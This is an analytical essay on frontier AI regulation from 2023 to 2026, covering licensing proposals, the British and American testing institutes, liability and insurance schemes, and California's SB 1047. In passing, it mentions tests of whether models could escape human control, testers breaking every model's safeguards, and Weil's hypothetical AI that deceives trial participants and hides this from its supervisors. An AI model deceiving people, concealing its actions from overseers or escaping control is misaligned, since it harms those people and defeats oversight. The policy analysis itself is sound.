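Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with an official veto based on the test data. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. A drug company also has a reason to be honest with the regulator about its current product, because it wants approval for the next one. AI developers would have a similar reason, since they release new models several times a year.

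Drug regulation has other advantages that AI regulation would lack. A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and the approval may then no longer clearly apply. Drug regulators know what harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability from large trials. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe, and testers may look only for the disasters they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

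Oversight would also take a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell say American government agencies have more than 60,000 bank examiners, while S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its whole office. Even drug regulators struggle to enforce some of their conditions. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26.

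Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. Like the defenders of testing, they point to the gradual growth of American drug law, which began in 1906 without a veto over most new medicines and gained one in the 1930s after advances in pharmacology and a series of crises. They suggest that regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, to learn what to measure before they gain the power to refuse approval. They also acknowledge that the worst harm might come while regulators are still learning, which is the plan's main weakness. A drug crisis could prompt a better law, but a sufficiently bad AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

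Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, asked whether a government could run such a scheme. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they argue that licensing needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and agreed tests, which would take months or even years to set up. The costs would fall hardest on small developers and could hold back useful safety research. But they find many of the same problems in disclosure, registration and auditing, so their argument gives little reason to think those milder rules are more feasible. They also think better design can reduce the problems.

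Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in 2023 that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and that governments could not enforce it, because the cost of training a model with given abilities keeps falling. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidising smaller organisations' compliance costs to address the concern about concentration. S. 5616 offered developers technical assistance but no money. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when an industry has few firms, because the regulator can then watch them all, so the trade-off between effective licensing and competition may be hard to avoid.

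Carpenter and Ezell partly address how a licence could be enforced. Companies that supply computing power could detect the largest training runs, and the rising cost of such runs limits how many firms can attempt them. But a licence has the same gaps as the partial pause that worried Karnofsky, because algorithms would keep improving and developers could move abroad. A licence could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps long enough to prepare defences, but could not keep it scarce permanently unless the authorities kept lowering the threshold and other countries joined in.

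### Why licensing lost ground in Washington

Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. Romney's bill did not appear until 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. It had already dropped the duty to wait for permission.

Libertarian groups and writers had opposed licensing almost from the start. According to Carpenter and Ezell, many of them argued that the country could rely on self-regulation, existing legal duties of care and lawsuits. Licensing also carried legal risk. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) find that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, though not enough to rule out regulation. They also find that a licensing scheme would have to satisfy the law on what agencies may do.

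By May 2025, the political mood had also changed, and licensing had lost Altman, its most prominent supporter in the industry. When he returned to the Senate that month, the hearing was about beating China in AI, and he told largely friendly senators that ill-considered regulation must not slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025). Graham had also raised China in 2023, but as a reason to seek controls with global effect.

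This history gives the crowding-out claim only weak support. S. 5616 did replace permission with a test and an optional veto, which fits the claim. But its sponsors said they wanted to address extreme risks while keeping American companies ahead of foreign adversaries and leaving room for new entrants. They did not argue that testing had made licences unnecessary. The libertarian critics mostly proposed lawsuits and self-regulation as alternatives to licensing, not government tests. Later bills revived parts of the licensing idea, including federal approval in the Sanders-Casar bill and licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act.

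## From November 2023: government testing institutes, and whether they took the place of laws

While senators in Washington were discussing licences, the British government decided to test models itself. Rishi Sunak announced the world's first AI safety institute in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he said, the government was building its own ability to evaluate models.

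Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought this far too bleak. He pointed out in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI works and map its risks.

The institute opened on 2 November and took over the testing and research of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100 million in funding. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the technology department, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023).

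The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the new body was "not a regulator". It would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, how they might harm society, whether their safeguards held and whether they could escape human control. It would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for any decision to release one, and companies would share information voluntarily. The department described a better understanding of AI as the first step, which would then inform regulation, whereas Sunak had presented testing as an alternative to writing laws.

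The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Neither institute could make a company hand over a model or stop its release.

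### Access by consent

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. According to Computer Weekly, by 2024 the Commons science committee was worried about reports that the British institute could not get access to some of these models. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers.

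In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the institute's access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally", according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

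A British law might not have prevented this. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, as MPs noted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a developer that the US government had asked to withhold a model would then have to delay its British launch or go against the wishes of one of the two governments.

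### The frontier bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. It then postponed the consultation that was supposed to precede a bill, and no bill followed. A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

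In February 2025 the government renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute. Narayan, who was not yet a minister, later said that AI had growing implications for national security and that the new name had probably helped attract certain kinds of specialist. The institute gained no power to compel companies.

When an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The 2026 King's Speech did not mention one, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

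The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not revived the bill and that his government had rejected a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI model in an emergency.

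Meanwhile, the campaign group ControlAI, whose adviser wrote *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

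In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering changes to a cybersecurity bill to require reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

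The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued for years that testing needs to be backed by statutory powers. Testers who work by invitation see only what a company chooses to show them. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company and advise ministers, but neither has to act.

### Washington steers releases without a licensing law

The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department relaunched it as the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations still central to its work (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

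In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process under which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the order ruled out turning the process into a de facto "licensing regime".

Later that month two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

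In August officials met technology executives to settle a review process for "closed" models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the White House would publish the details. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

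The government had some of the practical power of a licensing office but no published criteria for using it. Voluntary testing had not stopped officials from going further once they were alarmed, but they did so through requests, which a later administration could drop without asking Congress.

### What ministers said when MPs and peers asked for a law

British ministers have several times cited the institute as a reason not to legislate, as the political version of the crowding-out claim predicts. Sunak's "instead" is the clearest example, although his reason, that the government did not yet know enough about AI, would no longer apply once the institute had taught it enough.

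By 2026 ministers were making a different argument. In February Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, told Narayan that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. He replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, but that Britain had built the institute to assess models before release. He thought these assessments, combined with enforcement of existing laws after release, were "an appropriate starting position". The MP Chi Onwurah then asked about the institute's December 2025 report, in which testers had broken through the safeguards of every system they tried, and whether the government would put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan replied that he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform".

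The same thing happened in the House of Lords on 16 July. One peer objected that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and another asked whether an AI bill would bring clarity. The minister answered that the country was "extremely fortunate to have the AI Security Institute", and that the government would act if it found gaps in the law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Narayan had told Onwurah in February that he had not seen any single review of where the gaps were. He gave online safety as an area where the government had looked for gaps, found one and acted.

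These exchanges fit the crowding-out claim well. Members asked for approval or compulsion, and ministers offered them voluntary testing. In other answers, ministers did not cite the institute as a reason. Clark relied on existing regulators in 2025, and in January 2026 Narayan declined to speculate about future legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister who has already decided against a bill will use any available argument, so citing the institute doesn't prove that it influenced the decision.

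The timing is evidence against the institute being the main reason there was no law. The government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, without new legislation, in a white paper of March 2023, seven months before Sunak announced the institute. Labour promised a law on frontier AI when the institute had been open for eight months. If the institute's existence made a law seem unnecessary, it should have had that effect before Labour made the promise. Something else probably changed between July 2024 and December 2025, although ministers may have found the institute more reassuring as its access to models improved.

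### Other explanations, and other countries

A change of government partly explains what happened in Washington, where Trump removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews and later introduced his own reviews, which Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls "nominally voluntary". It explains less in Britain, where the party that took power in 2024 promised a law and then let it drop.

Pressure from Washington fits the British dates better, since Trump won his second election four months after the King's Speech. In February 2026 Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's pursuit of a technology deal with the United States was drawing it away from other partners. Narayan called the United States a key ally but listed the other governments he had been meeting. That exchange proves little, but the 17 days without access showed that Britain's testers depended on American goodwill,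 which gave ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel over regulation. The institute could discourage legislation in this way even if no minister thought it made a law unnecessary.

The CBI (2023), a British business lobby, welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush to regulate, though it asked for "immediate effective governance". Its approval doesn't show that lobbying caused the decision, and Sunak called the presumption in favour of innovation a point of principle. Labour had its own reasons to favour growth. The witness who described the narrow scope of Labour's bill also complained that its AI plan was ambitious about adoption but did little about risk.

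Other countries have combined testing and legislation differently.

| Jurisdiction | Testing body | AI law | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | No frontier law | Voluntary testing; general laws still apply |
| United States (federal) | Announced November 2023 | No frontier law | Voluntary testing, with informal pressure from the White House |
| Japan | February 2024 | May 2025 | A general duty to cooperate, with no fines |
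| South Korea | November 2024 | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Safety duties for the largest models |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | Proposed 2021, in force August 2024 | Binding duties, with fines |

South Korea passed its AI law a month after it opened its institute, so an institute does not by itself prevent legislation, though Korean lawmakers had been debating AI bills for years and the institute had no time to change their minds. Japan had an institute for more than a year before it passed a law, but that law mainly promotes AI. The European Union proposed its law two years before anyone founded an AI safety institute, and set up its AI Office largely to enforce it. Critics of testing would prefer this order, but the EU may also have legislated first because it already regulated technology companies heavily and few of the leading AI developers were European.

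The five jurisdictions can rule out only the strongest claim, that a government with a testing body will not legislate. They differ in too many ways to show whether an institute makes a law somewhat less likely. The British ministers' answers are better evidence for a weaker claim, that an institute makes it easier for a government to refuse a law it already has other reasons to avoid.

Abdu and Jacobs describe how that could happen. They argue that people talk about evaluations as if they were formal technical standards, which experts agree on through a recognised process. In their view, this lends authority to tests that AI companies help design, and moves decisions from regulators and specialists in fields such as civil rights to AI experts. Their argument is about how officials and companies justify testing, and doesn't establish that any particular bill would otherwise have passed.

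### What the expertise has been used for

The institute's defenders say it gave the British state knowledge it would otherwise lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and bringing skilled engineers into government at salaries below those in industry. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. A future regulator would need people and tools like these.

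In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed such a regulator. Its MPs praised the institute but found ten gaps in Britain's protections, including no legal right of access to models and no power to halt a dangerous one. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

A House of Commons select committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the UK's testing institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release. With a separate regulator, companies might continue to cooperate with the institute's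 researchers without treating every conversation as an inspection.

Twelve days after the committee published its report, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point. The institute had warned him that AI could become too capable for people to control, though it did not claim this was certain. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

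## The case for strict liability in place of required testing, 2023 to 2026

Strict liability makes a developer pay for whatever harm its model does, which gives the developer a reason to look for dangers itself, including those no official has thought of. The idea appeals to people who doubt that regulators can keep up with AI companies. Economists identified its main weaknesses decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

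### When economists prefer liability to regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave two reasons to prefer liability to regulation. Companies often know more than a regulator about the risks of their own work and the cost of reducing them. Courts also spend money only on the accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. But liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. A company may also escape a lawsuit because the victims can't tell who hurt them or the harm takes years to appear.

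All four points apply to frontier AI. Developers know their models better than officials do, but the worst accidents could cost far more than any developer owns, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved. Shavell's analysis therefore doesn't settle the choice between liability and required testing. Under that analysis, the case for liability would be weaker if a testing institute understood a model's dangers as well as the developer did, and stronger if developers had enough insurance to pay for a catastrophe.

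In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson asked whether a government should use both liability and safety regulation. They studied negligence, where a company that can't predict how much care a court will demand may take too little or too much. They found that a regulator can help by setting a minimum standard where the company would take too little care. If the company can also be sued, the minimum should be below the ideal level of care, because the threat of lawsuits leads the company to do more than the minimum. A required test could serve as such a minimum. Their argument is weaker under strict liability, because a company that must pay for harm however careful it was doesn't need to predict how much care a court will demand.

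### From testing with liability to testing with approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised January 2024) presents a mathematical model of the choice between strict liability and required testing for AI. A single developer decides how novel to make its product, and the harm to the public is more uncertain for more novel products. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or first try it on a small group to learn how harmful it is. This "beta testing" is broader than a capability evaluation because it measures harm to society from actual use. The developer suffers from the harm as any household does, but ignores the harm to others.

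Suppose a developer can sell a product to 99 households for a total of $100, which is the product's full value to them. The product benefits society only if it does less than $1 of harm to each of the 100 parties, including the developer. Without regulation, the developer keeps selling until its own share of the harm reaches $100.

Required testing alone doesn't stop a developer from selling a harmful product. A developer that learns from the test that its product does $3 of harm to each person still gains $97 by selling it. A regulator with a veto can stop that sale, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that the developer would still design too novel a product, because it bears only a small part of the harm from the products that pass.

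Under full liability in this version, the developer pays for all the harm, so its own gain matches society's. It therefore chooses the right level of novelty, tests when it should and withdraws harmful products.

The result changes if the developer can't pay in full. Suppose it never owes more than its $100 of revenue, and an untested product has a 1 percent chance of doing $200 of harm to each person and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm to all 100 people is $200, twice what the product is worth. The developer expects to lose only $3, made up of $1 in damages and $2 as its own share of the harm, so it sells without testing.

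Required testing corrects this even when damages are limited. A developer that learns its product is harmful withdraws it, because damages would take all its revenue and it would still bear its own share of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that combining required testing with limited liability came close to the best outcome. This combination fell short only for products so safe that testing them wasted time, and they expected tests to be short compared with a product's life. Developers would not need permission to release a product.

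The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reached a different conclusion. It assumes that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products will do, and that the regulator can't observe what they believe. Liability then fails even if developers have unlimited money, because they expect to pay less than the regulator thinks they will. A tax charged in advance could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But more optimistic developers would owe more, so they would all have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

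Their new recommendation is a two-stage permit. When uncertainty is high, the regulator limits how many people may use the product at first, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this reaches the best outcome without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs. It also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm, though they checked that case only for developers who share society's beliefs. In January 2024 they considered approval insufficient, but by May 2026 they considered it sufficient and no longer recommended liability.

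The result reverses partly because the developer in the newer model already has a product, and so can't respond to the approval rule by designing something riskier, the response that made approval fail in the earlier model. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developers turn out to be right, the same policy holds back useful products. Both versions assume that a trial on a few users limits harm, which would not hold for a model that could escape during the trial. Their broader advice, which is close to Shavell's, is that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them little and can pay damages, and that testing with approval works better when those conditions fail.

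### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to fix liability law rather than replace it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a far smaller disaster could still bankrupt the company responsible. He proposes two changes to American tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

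The first is strict liability. Today an injured person would usually have to prove that the developer was careless by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, explains that courts don't count a decision not to build the system as such a precaution. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) compares this with driving. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they used established safety techniques, even though no known techniques make highly capable models reliably safe.

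The law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to the list, or legislatures could instruct them to.

Weil's second change would base punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation, on the disaster that could have happened. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe,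 an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each a further $20 million in punitive damages.

### A company that cannot pay for its disaster

A hypothetical company shows what these damages are meant to do. The company has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster and a 20 percent chance of a near miss, a small accident that could have been much worse. The company could halve both risks for $2 billion.

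That precaution is worth buying for society because it cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, which saves $2.5 billion on average. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it owns, so it expects to save only $0.25 billion and doesn't buy the precaution.

With near-miss damages, a court charges the company for the $450 billion that it could never pay after a disaster. One percent of $450 billion is $4.5 billion. The company pays only if a near miss occurs, and the chance of that is one in five, so the court has to charge five times as much, or $22.5 billion. The table leaves out ordinary compensation for the near miss.

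| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, to society | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Disaster, to the company | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Near-miss damages, to the company | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion |

The company now saves $2.5 billion by spending $2 billion, exactly as society does, and it accepts.

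Weil's drug-trial example sets the award equal to the risk the company imposed, without dividing by the chance of a near miss. If such a failure had only a one-in-five chance, a $2 billion award would cost the company $400 million on average, a fifth of that risk. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he spoke of spreading the expected cost of a catastrophe across the cases that companies can pay for, which does imply the division.

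The scheme fails when near misses are so unlikely that the required award exceeds what the company owns. In the example, this happens once the chance of a near miss falls below 9 percent. At 5 percent, the award would have to be $90 billion. Weil accepts that liability does little about disasters that arrive without warning.

A company might also prevent near misses without making a disaster less likely. Suppose a different $2 billion measure halved the near misses but did nothing about the disaster. At $22.5 billion an award, the measure would save the company $2.25 billion, so the company would buy it, and the public would be no safer from the disaster. Weil conceded this problem to readers of his summary. He wanted the formula to give heavy weight to how far preventing the small accident would also prevent the large one. In the example, a court that knew both probabilities would raise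 the award to $45 billion and remove the incentive, but it would need the kind of evidence that testers are still learning to produce.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times larger. No precedent bases such damages on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so, and legislation could settle the rules before the first case.

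Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, is narrower. It would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a person did it, as long as neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to show what the developer should have done differently.

### Should liability fill gaps or come first?

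Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argued that tort law should have an important but subsidiary role. If forced to choose between tort law and regulation, they would choose regulation. Until the United States has such regulation, lawsuits can fill part of the gap, and afterwards lawsuits can push companies to do more than the rules require. Regulation would also help people who sue, since courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

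They share Shavell's doubts about victims who can't trace the cause of their harm and companies that can't pay. Judges also sometimes refuse to impose enormous liability because it seems unfair. Election interference may do great damage without causing anyone an injury that a court can compensate. And tort law develops slowly, because judgments can take years or decades and most claims settle first.

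*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes a first major batch of lawsuits, many over chatbots that allegedly contributed to suicides. In one, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies. By January 2026 the company and Google had agreed to settle that case and four related ones. None of the lawsuits in the batch concerned a catastrophe, so they offer little guidance on what a developer would owe after a near miss.

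Weil replied that a statute could make the rules clear in advance, and that companies respond to expected liability as well as past judgments. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder, but regulators face a similar problem when they decide how strict to be. Weil argues that a jury is better placed than regulators because it has seen how a particular system failed. In the podcast he added that juries only need to avoid consistently erring in one direction.

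The jury's advantage depends on a survivable failure happening first. A regulator who requires tests before release has less information, but may prevent the accident the jury would have learned from. Weil's better argument is that a regulator can compel companies to use existing precautions but has few ways to make them invent better ones, whereas a company that pays for every accident has an incentive to do so. Weil thinks this incentive matters especially for AI because nobody can write down rules that would make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

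The two sides also disagree about how policy should account for AI's benefits to people who never pay the developer. These benefits may be large, so a company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back useful products. Ramakrishnan uses this argument to defend negligence over strict liability. Weil would make developers pay for the harm but would reward the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes.

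Developers' optimism is a harder problem for Weil. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that the companies keenest to release models could be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. Guerreiro and colleagues modeled much the same worry mathematically in May 2026. Yet Weil counts it as an advantage of liability that it works "despite widespread disagreement" about risk. Both claims can be true. Lawmakers can adopt strict liability without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, whereas setting a test threshold would require some agreement. Once the law is in force, though, its effect on a developer depends on what that developer believes about the risk. If the invented company thought both of its risks were a tenth of their true size, it would expect the precaution to save it only $0.25 billion, even with near-miss damages, and would again decline to take it.

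Liability may even discourage testing. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, which is dangerous when society relies on them to discover those risks. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. In 2024 he and his co-authors had suggested strict liability as one possible remedy, since a victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less use for the company's internal records. The punitive damages Weil proposes could bring the problem back, because a victim's lawyer would use an internal test that found a 1 percent chance of disaster to ask for a larger award. This is a strong reason not to replace required testing with liability, because a company can't avoid creating the evidence if the law makes it test.

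Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, himself identifies further gaps in what liability can do. Every developer can copy a rival's safety research, so each has too little reason to pay for its own, and he suggests prizes and subsidies. Some harm is too indirect for a lawsuit. For example, a company might publish details of its model that help rivals catch up, and the leaders might then hurry and take less care. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability, and courts might struggle to collect damages from those with few assets in the victims' country. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Weil also doubts that companies can protect their models from state hackers, and accepts that this may require prescriptive rules and government help.

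He doesn't object to safety rules as such. In the podcast, his main concern was that a judge might read a new federal safety regime as displacing state tort law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A testing law could then displace liability even if no lawmaker had intended it. Congress can prevent this by adding a savings clause, which states that the new rules leave existing claims intact. Some legislators may want the opposite, a shield from lawsuits for companies that comply. Van der Merwe and colleagues would treat even a conditional shield with caution, because it would weaken the incentive to do more than the rules require.

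### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes mandatory insurance as a check on optimistic developers. The required coverage would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, forecast before training and measured before release, so this part of his plan depends on capability tests. A developer could go ahead only if it could buy an affordable policy or if its investors put up enough capital to cover the risk themselves. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. The insurance requirement was still part of his framework in 2026, according to the Harvard (2026) notice for a talk he was to give there in February.

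In the invented example, an insurer that knew the true risks would charge about $5 billion to cover everything the company might have to pay, before adding its own costs and profit. If the company took the precaution, the insurer would charge about $2.5 billion. The company would therefore spend the $2 billion on the precaution to save $2.5 billion on its premium, whatever it believed about its model.

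The insurer would need enough money to make that promise. Weil said in April 2024 that existing policies tended to cover no more than around $10 billion, less than half of one near-miss award in the example. His paper had assumed that companies could insure against losses of up to $1 trillion, but he thought the real limit was unsettled. He would start from a low figure and let a developer raise it by proving that it could buy more cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually insist on a limit of their own. Insurers may also find it impossible to price a catastrophe without precedent, and there is disagreement over how well they monitor the companies they cover.

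The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance, but it limits what they owe after an accident and leaves the public to bear much of the cost beyond that. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can control the risk that the operator no longer pays for. Nobody can yet do the same for highly capable AI, so he wants the developer or its insurer to bear the whole risk.

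Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers in 2025 to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and see them as a sign of how uncertain and disputed the risks are. These exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as the few that build frontier models. A company whose policy excludes AI must buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, most developers would in effect face a moratorium, while the richest could continue by putting up their own capital.

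## 2024 to 2026: which state and European laws passed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that combined required testing with liability for harm. In August the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

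### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

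Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

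If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. No official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

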